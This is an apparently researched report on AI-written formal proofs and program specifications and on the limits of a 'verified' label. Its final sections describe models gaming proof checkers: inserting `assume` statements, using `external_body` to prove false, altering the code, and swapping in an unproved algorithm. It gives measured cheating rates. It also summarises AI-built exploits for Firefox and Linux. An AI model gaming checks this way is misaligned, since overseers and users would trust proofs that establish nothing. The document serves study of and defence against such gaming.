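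Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each statement has this form:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory-safety error or failed assertion
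```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only sample them. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant whose *kernel* checks every step and rejects any proof with a faulty one. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but still has to trust the kernel, the formal statement and the model of the machine.

If "exits normally" is meant literally, the property also rules out endless loops, which many runtime-error checks don't, and failed assertions. If a fuzz test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, a no-crash proof would therefore establish part of functional correctness. But a proof for a test that only feeds bytes to a decoder doesn't constrain the output.

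The premises that EconoTimes reports leave out several kinds of run:

| Premise | Runs outside the proof |
|---|---|
| The program starts at one of the 239 entry points | calls to functions that these tests never reach, or with settings they never use |
| The input is smaller than 64 MB | larger files |
| The program is a RISC-V binary | x86 and ARM versions, which the compiler translates separately |
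| It has one thread | two calls that interfere, as with the shared position `pos` |
| It is statically linked, with all library code inside | systems that load a different version of a library |
| Linux behaves as modelled | any real behaviour that the model lacks |
| The memory budget is fixed | runs with a different amount of memory |

RISC-V is an open processor design, and most servers and phones use other processors. Still, a proof about the compiled program covers the instructions that the processor will execute, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct. CBMC and Kani need that assumption because they analyse code before compilation is finished, and a compiler error can introduce a fault after the check.

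The average is about two entry points per library, and a library may have hundreds of functions. EconoTimes notes that the result doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

#### Proof sizes and bugs

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The work took a few weeks. A typical proof has around 600,000 lines, according to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, an article from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна. At that length, 239 proofs would come to 143 million lines, which is compatible with Smith's total. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines for the same project, but that figure may include proofs the project later replaced or discarded. Nobody could review even 180 million lines by hand, so the result depends on the kernel.

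The news site also reports that the project uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. One was a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A bounded checker would need an enormous formula to reach that bug, and a fuzzer biased toward small inputs would probably never generate the input that triggers it. This bug is an exception to the small-scope argument and a good reason to want a proof without an unwinding bound.

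A third bug was an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on open files. Another was a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. A no-crash property doesn't rule out that kind of error unless a fuzz test asserts the restriction, so Claude may have noticed it while working on something else.

Claude patched bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the changed programs. Those proofs apply to the patched code, so users of an older release don't benefit until they install the fix. Anthropic said it would publish the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the statements for programs Claude could not prove. It has invited others to verify the results independently.

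#### A strong method and a weak property

If Claude proved the same statement for the repaired `expand`, the result would cover every message under 64 MB, far more than any bounded check of the function in the earlier sections. The function would still shorten its output without telling the caller. A single test that sends (17, x) and expects either 17 bytes or an error would find this, because it checks a stronger property than the proof does, though for only one execution.

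Keles remarks that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems with that label can still have bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a related point about an Anthropic engineer's use of an AI model to formalise a software library in the proof language Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult. Their point about the formal model is right, but it applies less to the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, which concern the compiled program itself and need to model only the machine and operating system around it.

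A proof of a strong property can also cover too little of the code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover. A proof that a static binary can't crash would have covered the runtime too.

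### Bugs that break a program's own rules

Finding errors other than crashes requires knowing the rule that the program should follow. For `expand`, one such rule is that the returned length equals the sum of the counts unless the function reports an error. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports Anthropic's measurements of how well language models find violations of such rules and how much knowing the rule in advance helps them.

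The benchmark has 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine come from the database SQLite, eight from the PNG library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. An input counted as a rediscovery if the old and fixed versions produced different outputs or return values. Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug counted as found if any run succeeded.

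In the blind runs, the model had only the code. In the informed runs, the researchers also supplied the rule that the bug violates. These are the numbers of bugs found with Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a language model | 0 | 2 |

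In code review, the model works as an agent, examining the source and testing its suspicions. The informal proofs are arguments about correctness that no proof checker verifies. The informed figure for symbolic execution counts only bugs that the engine confirmed. The model had noticed 13 bugs in that trial just by reading the code, and the engine missed most of them and added little.

Informal proofs found all 21 bugs when the rule was supplied, up from 8 without it. This suggests that models can usually find a violation once they are given the rule, and that working out the rule from the code is harder. The researchers also say this remains difficult. A runtime-error check avoids this difficulty because the language defines the rules, which are the same for every program.

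The informed figures probably overstate how much writing rules down would help a developer. The researchers supplied the exact rule that the code breaks, which also hints at where to look. Developers on a real project have many rules and don't know which ones the code violates. The scoring is also generous because it assumes that a successful input came from correct reasoning. With 1,000 attempts, some could succeed by luck, but luck probably explains few of the successes, since fuzzing found no bugs in the blind setting and one in the informed setting.

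Newer models find more bugs than older ones without the rule. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. The models may have remembered some of them. When the researchers asked models about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. There were nine bugs that no model recognised. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine. Mythos 5.2's success on the nine is better evidence of reasoning than its success on the other twelve.

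The runs also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects. A language model confirmed them and removed duplicates, so the number may include mistakes. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

In separate tests, the researchers found new flaws in current software. One was in the update process of Caliptra, a security component that should let a chip run only firmware whose origin it has checked. The flaw could let unverified firmware run. Another flaw allowed a local macOS user to take ownership of certain files and gain full control of the machine. Based on the published descriptions, neither flaw requires a bad memory access, so a runtime-error check would probably miss both.

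Logic errors in a checker can also let memory errors through. The Linux kernel accepts small programs from users, called eBPF programs, if they pass a built-in verifier's safety checks. The verifier tracks the range of values each variable can have, much like the interval analysis of `expand`. Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in this verifier. They also found that the Rust compiler could accept code that accessed freed memory even though the code had no "unsafe" parts. Not every such bug makes a tool approve a dangerous program, but the Rust bug does, and it affects anyone who relies on the compiler to rule out access to freed memory.

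### What the absence of runtime errors is worth for security

Memory errors are dangerous because an attacker can sometimes use them to take over a program. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes the usual case, in which a program writes too much into memory and corrupts other data. The original `expand` can write up to 1,004 bytes past the end of `buf`, and the sender chooses their values in up to four runs. A program often stores, near a local array like `buf`, the address where it will continue after the current function. If the sender can change that address, the program may continue somewhere else.

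Language models have made such attacks cheaper. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. The model turned 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%) into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice, while the earlier Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that every attempt started from a crash someone had already found, that the test removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. Separately, the company turned a known memory error in the Linux kernel into full control of the machine in under a day for less than $2,000.

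Most crashes are much less serious than that. Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program executes next. On roughly 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times and level 2 about 100 times. A proof that a program never crashes rules out level 1, and therefore all five levels, for the entry point it covers and under its premises. Developers then don't have to work out which crashes an attacker could exploit, a judgement that becomes less reliable as the attacker's tools improve.

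The benefit is greatest for C code that reads untrusted input, such as decoders and network parsers. For `expand`, the repair reduces the worst outcome from a possible takeover to a shortened message. Rust's compiler already prevents most memory errors, so proving that a Rust program never panics mainly rules out crashes that outsiders could trigger. The check is less useful for programs that move money or control permissions. Anthropic found that almost all the vulnerabilities in its work on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, came from logic bugs.

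## What a full proof of functional correctness adds

A proof can rule out every logic bug only if it has a complete statement of what the program should do, called a *functional specification*. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that relates the input to the output. The specification does not restrict how the program computes the result. A good specification accepts all correct programs and no others.

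### The specification of `expand`

For `expand`, the specification can start with a mathematical function that gives the right output for any message:

```
decode(empty message) = nothing
decode(one byte)      = nothing
decode(c, v, rest)    = v repeated c times, then decode(rest)
```

The second line settles what happens to an odd byte at the end, which is that the decoder ignores it. A designer who would rather reject damaged messages has to write a different line. The contract then uses `decode`:

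```
requires:  in points to n readable bytes
           out points to cap writable bytes, and cap < SIZE_MAX
           in and out do not overlap

ensures:   if decode(in) has at most cap bytes, the function returns
           its length, and out begins with decode(in)
           otherwise, the function returns ERROR
```

`ERROR` stands for `SIZE_MAX`, the largest value of `size_t`, which can't be a valid length because `cap` is smaller. The earlier repair, which stops writing when the buffer is full, violates this contract. This version satisfies it:

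```c
size_t o = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i + 1 < n; i += 2) {
    uint8_t count = in[i];
    uint8_t value = in[i + 1];
    if (count > cap - o)
        return ERROR;
    for (uint8_t j = 0; j < count; j++)
        out[o++] = value;
}
return o;
```

A deductive verifier also needs an invariant for each loop. Write `out[a..b)` for the bytes from index a up to but not including b, and s for the value of `o` when the inner loop starts:

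```
outer loop:  i <= n  and  o <= cap
             decode(in) = out[0..o) followed by decode(in[i..n))

inner loop:  j <= count  and  o = s + j  and  s + count <= cap
             out[0..s) is unchanged, and out[s..o) is j copies of value
```

At the start, `i` and `o` are 0, so the outer invariant holds trivially: `decode(in)` equals itself. Each iteration moves the output of one pair from the part still to come into the part already written. When the loop ends, at most one byte is left, and it decodes to nothing, so the buffer holds the whole output. If the function returns `ERROR`, the bytes written so far and the next run together exceed `cap`. The full output is at least that long, so the error is justified. The function also terminates, because `n - i` shrinks in every outer iteration and `count - j` shrinks in every inner one.

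Language models can now find invariants of this kind. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 took about two minutes to prove the correctness of a function that reverses the digits of an integer. It used the invariant that continuing from the current state always leads to the expected answer. The outer invariant of `expand` has the same form.

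### What this proof rules out

The proof excludes most of the failures from the earlier sections:

| Failure that a partial check missed | Why the proof excludes it |
|---|---|
| An overflow after more iterations than the bound allows | The invariants cover any number of iterations |
| An overflow with counts above 4, which the harness left out | The contract allows every count |
| An output that is shortened without warning | The result must be the full length or `ERROR` |
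| A function that only returns 0, or writes `count` instead of `value` | The buffer must contain `decode(in)` |
| An inner loop that never ends | `count - j` must keep shrinking |

A developer could still add a precondition that limits counts to 4, but the proof of the caller would then fail, since the caller can't guarantee that limit for network data.

The proof rules out the crash after `recv` fails only if the contract for `recv` includes the return value −1. The caller has to show that the message buffer has `n` readable bytes. With −1 included, `n` can be 2^64 − 1, so the caller's proof fails, as it should. If the contract instead limits the result to between 0 and 8, the proof succeeds, but the real program still crashes when `recv` fails. A deductive proof needs the same assumptions about the operating system as a bounded check.

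To prove full correctness, the contract also has to forbid `in` and `out` from overlapping. If a caller decoded a message in place, the function would overwrite pairs it hadn't read yet. A bounds check doesn't need this premise, because every access stays inside a buffer whether or not the two overlap.

The contract also leaves some behaviour unspecified. It doesn't restrict the bytes after the decoded output, so a reused buffer can still leak old data, or how long the function takes, which matters for code that handles secret keys. So even a proof against this carefully written specification isn't a complete guarantee.

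### Absent, weak and wrong specifications

A verifier can accept `expand` under each of these contracts:

```
absent:  requires valid buffers
         ensures  (nothing)

weak:    requires valid buffers
         ensures  the result is ERROR, or out begins with decode(in)

wrong:   requires valid buffers
         ensures  out holds each count, repeated value times
```

Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks memory accesses and usually termination, so the result is about as strong as the proofs in the previous section. Fuzzing the verified zlib implementation exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime and also a denial-of-service bug in behaviour that had no specification.

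A function that returns `ERROR` for every message satisfies the weak postcondition. The stronger contract rules out such a function by allowing an error only when the output doesn't fit.

The wrong postcondition swaps the two bytes of each pair, so a correct decoder fails the check and a decoder with the same mix-up passes. A developer with working code would notice the mistake when the proof failed. If a model writes both the specification and the code from the same misunderstanding, the code matches the specification, and no failed proof reveals the mistake.

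Even expert reviewers overlook weak postconditions. *VeriContest* is a set of 1,006 programming-competition problems, each with a specification, Rust code and a proof for the verifier Verus. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) turned its postconditions into executable programs and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs, a method they call *Post2Exe*. They found 60 incomplete postconditions that had passed manual review. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there, but the original postcondition also accepted (−9, −8). The same test would expose the weak contract for `expand`, which accepts `ERROR` as the answer to the message (2, a) even when the buffer has 16 bytes.

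### How often "verified" comes without a specification

Vempaty and colleagues divide the question of whether model-written code is verified into three, which they call surfaces:

- *Surface A, acceptance:* does the verifier accept the program?
- *Surface B, binding:* does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function that the specification defines?
- *Surface C, fidelity:* does the specification capture what the user wanted?

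The paper's example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. The specification defines a predicate `MaxCorrect`. If the function has no postcondition, it can pass A but fails B because nothing uses `MaxCorrect`. If the postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate only requires the result to be at least 0, the function passes A and B but may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, which fails C.

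The first experiment reproduced a 2025 system in which a model solves Python tasks by writing solutions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A compiler then converts the Dafny code to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions for every task in three benchmarks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
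| Share of accepted solutions with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted solutions that also pass Surface B | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the prompt that the researchers copied from the original system. Its example has no postcondition and puts the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model followed the example. Most of the code was good, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of the HumanEval solutions passed that benchmark's basic tests. Dafny's acceptance showed little more than that the code was well formed, terminated and met its local proof obligations.

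Vempaty and colleagues warn that a postcondition that references no separate predicate isn't necessarily empty. For a function that doubles a number, `r == 2 * x` is a complete postcondition, but it fails Surface B because it names no separate predicate. A named predicate that is always true passes. Some of the unbound postconditions, found in 3.4% of accepted HumanEval solutions, may therefore be good. Another 94.7% of accepted solutions have no postcondition at all, so the fairest reading is that at most one in nineteen came with a proof about its output.

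The second experiment used the researchers' own system, VCG, which rejects every component that fails Surface B and converts the accepted Dafny code to Rust. Its fully verified programs still failed some hidden tests, which the model never sees:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Of those, failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

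These failures could have come from bad specifications or from errors in the conversion to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. The study gives no breakdown. Hidden tests also can't reveal a weak specification if the code happens to be right, so the researchers tested the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, using Post2Exe and a comparison with the reference preconditions. Only 535 met every requirement. By that standard, about a third of the 1,545 "fully verified" programs had both working code and an adequate specification.

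A weak specification does no immediate harm to working code, but it becomes a problem when someone later changes the code, reruns the proof and takes a pass as evidence that the change was safe.

### Code at the edge of a proof

The best-known study of bugs in verified systems, published in 2017 by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but no errors in the verified protocols. The bugs came from assumptions about what the proofs didn't cover, and most were where verified code met unverified code, for example in the layer that handles files and network messages.

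Someone still has to choose those assumptions. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, which reports on proofs for cryptographic code, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) found that choosing which facts to assume about an external interface was a design decision their AI provers couldn't make.

Their method also depends on software that translates Rust into Lean, because Lean checks only the translation. Klaus and colleagues avoided some kinds of Rust code because one of their two translators is known to change its meaning. Serbanuta and colleagues had to alter the code or a specification helper in 27 of 1,007 problems before their translator could handle them. In two cases, they replaced hash tables with simple searches through a list. They ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the Rust originals. This is good evidence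 that the translator handled those programs correctly, but readers have to trust it for the other 902.

A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. For C, the verified compiler CompCert removes most of the need for that assumption. Klaus and colleagues cite CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4 to show that full verification of production software is possible, but each took many person-years.

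### Bugs in solvers and proof checkers

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus depend on their solvers being correct, but solvers are large programs with bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a widely used solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its data.

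Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq depend on a small kernel, but the kernel can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that allowed its kernel to accept a proof of "False". A proof of "False" can be used to prove any statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). An attacker needs a *metaprogram* to exploit it, meaning a program that runs in the same process as the kernel while Lean is processing a file. Metaprograms could already be used to get a bad proof accepted in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

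The second bug was more serious because it also got past comparator, according to the notes for the following release (Lean, 2026). When the definition of a new data type nested one type inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type and left out parameters that no field of the type used. It never checked the arguments for those parameters, so an argument of the wrong type could lead to a proof of "False".

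The bug came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. This timeline comes from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

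The false proof got past both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a second, independently written checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but that version had a different one, and the proof was designed to exploit both bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its code for data types is a port of the kernel's. A second checker is therefore most useful if different people wrote it from scratch and the user keeps it up to date.

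The trusted part of Lean is also larger than its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting strings, and the kernel was sound.

These bugs probably affect few software proofs written in good faith. The July 28 bug, for example, can be triggered only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end rejects the faulty argument. The bugs matter more when an untrusted person or program supplies the proof, but even then a user can update Lean and run a second checker. No comparable tool can confirm that a specification is the right one, so specifications are the weaker point in practice.

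### Generating the specification, code and proof together

VeriContest measures how often a model can produce all three parts from a description in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result:

| Task for GPT-5.5 | Success on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% |
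| Write the proof, given the specification and code | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.76% |

If the three steps failed independently, the overall result would be the product of the first three rates, 7.7%, which is close to the actual result. On 687 of the LeetCode problems, VCG scored 7.79% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.51%, but VCG had an advantage because it could repair its proofs after an error.

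The proof rate is already out of date. GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a 200-problem sample when allowed up to ten rounds of repair. By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had Lean proofs for all 1,007 problems in the version of the benchmark they used. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs at a median cost of $1.20 each, and Lean accepted 71% at the first official check. They also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 49 when allowed ten attempts. Earlier in the year, Klaus and colleagues had still needed people to find loop invariants, though for a different kind of code.

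Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. Because Lean's kernel checked the proofs, this affiliation affects the choice of benchmark more than the result. The original Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, so Opus 5.5 may have been trained on them. That could explain part of its success on the Verus task, but there were no Lean proofs of these theorems to train on.

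The model received the specification and the code, so 100% isn't an end-to-end rate. If proofs always succeeded and nothing else changed, GPT-5.5's other two rates would still limit its end-to-end rate to about 56%. Specifications would then cause nearly all the failures. Newer models probably write better specifications, but the figures above don't show by how much.

Specification quality is also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues tested model-written specifications for HumanEval by asking a model to prove in Rocq that each specification accepts known correct outputs, and then looking for wrong outputs that the specification also accepts. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These scores are low mostly because the proofs were hard for models from late 2025. Even the best model could complete the proofs for correct outputs for only 30.49% of the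 specifications that experts had written by hand, so 28.05% is close to what good specifications get in this test.

Vendors report much higher numbers. Logical Intelligence (2026) claims 100% on Verina, another benchmark with separate tasks for specifications, code and proofs, but doesn't say in its announcement which task the score is for. VeriContest problems are also easier to specify than most software. The median solution has 33 lines, the description states exactly what the answer should be, and there are no files, networks or other programs to model.

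### Advocates and sceptics

The people building these tools base their case mainly on progress in mathematics. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the start-up &Truth, tells Metz that "we can apply the same formal methods to verifying software". In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), Carina Hong, who runs Axiom, calls code verification "probably the next frontier". Ilya Sergey, &Truth's chief scientist, compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge, according to Inc. Russia. The same article credits a tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues with verifying the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months.

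The bridge comparison also holds in a way Sergey may not intend. Like a proof, an engineer's calculations depend on assumptions, and a bridge can fail because an assumption about its loads or materials was wrong.

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, argues that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. Wilson has an obvious interest, since Antithesis (2026) sells automated testing and promotes it as the answer to unreliable model-written code. His experience still fits the 2017 study, but it would be stronger evidence if the article reported whether the flaws were in the proved part, its specification or the code around it.

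June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification firm Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure when AI writes the specifications too. This is the more important objection, because it applies even when every proof is valid and the hardware works. The results for VCG support it, since fewer than half of the verified programs that passed hidden tests also had an adequate specification.

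Barrett and Hong are probably right that proofs are becoming easy to produce, and VeriContest is strong evidence for it. Such proofs help most where people already agree on a short, independent definition of the right answer. Cryptography has many such definitions, and Klaus and colleagues could take some of theirs from an existing mathematical library. `decode` also has one, in three lines that a person can check by hand. Nobody has such a definition for a social media service, and one written by a model would have to rest on guesses about what the service's users want.

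## What a pass is worth when a model repairs code until it passes

Someone deciding whether to use a program that has passed a check wants to know how likely it is to be correct. A verification claim doesn't give that probability, which depends partly on how the program was made to pass. Coding agents often edit the code and rerun the checker until it reports success.

### Counting correct functions

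In an invented example, a model writes 100 functions. Sixty are correct, 20 have a bug that the check catches, and 20 have only *silent errors*, meaning bugs that the check can't detect. The check passes 80 functions, of which 60 are correct, so a pass raises the probability of correctness from 60% to 75%.

The developer still needs working versions of the 20 rejected functions. The model could rewrite each one from scratch until it passes. If every attempt has the same odds as the first, three quarters of the replacements are correct too.

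The other option is to give the model the counterexample and have it repair the rejected code. Suppose repair turns half of the caught bugs into correct code and the other half into silent errors.

| | Functions that pass | Correct functions among them | Chance that a passing function is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Regeneration until success | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Repair until success | 100 | 70 | 70% |

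Repair has increased the number of correct functions from 60 to 70. But a pass is now weaker evidence that a function is correct, and because every function passes, the result no longer distinguishes correct functions from incorrect ones.

Once a function has passed, its repair history still indicates how likely it is to be correct. Functions that passed at the first attempt are correct 75% of the time, but those that passed after repair are correct only 50% of the time. A tool can preserve this information by recording the number of repair rounds, whereas a plain "verified" label omits it.

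Repair doesn't have to make a pass worth less. Let c be the share of functions that are correct at first, s the share with silent errors, and r the share of successful repairs that produce correct code:

```
value of a pass before repair:   c / (c + s)
repair lowers this value if:     r < c / (c + s)
```

In the example, the threshold is 75%. If the model had truly fixed 16 of the 20 caught bugs (80%), then 76% of the passing programs would be correct.

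Regeneration keeps the value of a pass at 75% only if all the functions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model gets 50 easy functions right 90% of the time, with 5% caught bugs and 5% silent errors, and 50 hard ones right 30% of the time, with 35% caught bugs and 35% silent errors. The averages are still 60% correct, 20% caught bugs and 20% silent errors. But the model regenerates the hard functions until they pass, and only 46% of those passes are correct. Regeneration alone therefore lowers the value of a pass to about 70% across all 100 functions.

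### How repair hides a bug

When CBMC reports that the message (17, x) overflows the buffer in `expand`, at least three edits make the counterexample disappear. The model can make `expand` return an error when a run doesn't fit, make it silently shorten the output, or leave it alone and limit the counts to 4 in the harness. Only the first edit is correct, but the check succeeds after all three, and a loop that stops at the first success doesn't favour the correct one.

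The Dafny pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced has a verify-and-repair loop, and their counts make it possible to calculate how much Dafny's acceptance added:

| Share of solutions that passed the tests | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all solutions | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Among solutions that Dafny accepted | 93.5% | 65.2% | 59.8% |

Acceptance therefore added between 1 and 5 percentage points. These figures are upper limits, because the first row counts every rejected solution as a failure and some may have been correct. The small gain is unsurprising, since about nine in ten accepted solutions have no postcondition.

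On HumanEval, the 86 accepted solutions that had a postcondition passed the tests 14 percentage points less often than the 1,539 that had none. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this doesn't show that writing them makes solutions worse.

### One misunderstanding in three places

A pass is also weak evidence if one model writes the code, the harness and the specification. The messages for `expand` come from the network, but suppose the model writes all three as if they came from the program's own encoder, which never produces large counts. It leaves out the bounds check, limits the counts in the harness to 4, and writes a precondition that the counts add up to at most `cap`. All three files contain the same mistake, so the check passes even though the model didn't try to defeat the checker.

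Having a separate author write the specification helps to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes. If the model and an independent specification author each misread one request in ten, both misread only one in a hundred. Even then, they will often misread it differently, so the proof fails and someone investigates. If the same model writes both the code and the specification, nearly all of the ten requests in a hundred that it misreads can get through.

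Using a second model may not make the mistakes independent, because the request often causes them. Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 Python tasks. More than four fifths of the bugs were visible in a plain-language description of what the code did. The largest group of these, 44% to 47%, came from prompts that left something out. The models filled the gaps with plausible guesses, such as dropping records the user wanted to keep or returning a default value instead of reporting an error.

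The sender's format for `expand` might use a count of 0 to mean 256, since a run of length zero is useless. If the request doesn't mention this, every model used will probably decode a zero as no output, so the code, tests and specifications they write will all agree.

### Exploiting the checker

In an honest shared error, the checker fully tests the wrong statement, whereas in an *exploit*, the model changes something so that the checker no longer tests the statement it was given. This distinction doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A tool can often find an exploit by comparing the files from before and after the model's work, but that comparison doesn't reveal a shared error.

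Adding an assumption is the simplest exploit. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example for Verus in which a function should return whether every number in a list is below a limit `t`. Slightly shortened, the model's version is:

```rust
for i in 0..l.len() {
    if l[i] >= t { return false; }
}
assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
true
```

The `assume` line states what Verus was supposed to prove. This function happens to be correct, but Verus would also accept it if the loop skipped the first number.

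*TLA-Verus* (2026) lists other ways to skip a proof in Verus. The marker `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's postcondition without checking the function's body. A model can put this marker on a lemma whose postcondition is `false` and then use the lemma to prove anything, and Verus will still report zero errors.

Models also change the program. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that should only have added loop invariants replaced `b := a + 1` with `b := a`. A simpler invariant is enough for the new loop, but the proof is then about a different program. The coding agent in the AutoSOUP study went further and verified a simplified copy of the function instead of the real one.

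Translating a specification can weaken its postconditions before any proof begins. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. A second model compared each translation with its source to catch changes such as replacing a complex postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

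Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) report the most elaborate exploit in *Vero*, a benchmark in which agents write code and proofs for 43 software libraries translated into Lean. One task was to compute the length of the shortest path through a network. The agent defined the function as "any number that satisfies the specification, if there is one", which made the proof trivial but gave the computer nothing to run. It then used a Lean attribute to have the computer run a real shortest-path algorithm instead. The proof covered only the definition, not that algorithm. The algorithm's output matched the reference on all 20,440 networks compared, so testing would not have exposed the exploit.

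### How often models do this

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) provide one of the clearest measurements in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. They removed the proofs from 849 functions in eight verified Rust systems and asked models to write new ones, keeping the code and specifications fixed. The models could run Verus any number of times. The prompt prohibited assumptions and changes to the code or contracts, and included an instruction to run a cheat checker that reports such changes.

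| Model | Tasks with cheating, no cheat checker | With the cheat checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | below 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | below 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | below 1.5% |

The remaining cheating tended to happen when a model couldn't find a proof, so the rate is probably higher on hard tasks, where a developer most needs the proof to be real. The table covers models from 2025 and doesn't show how newer ones behave.

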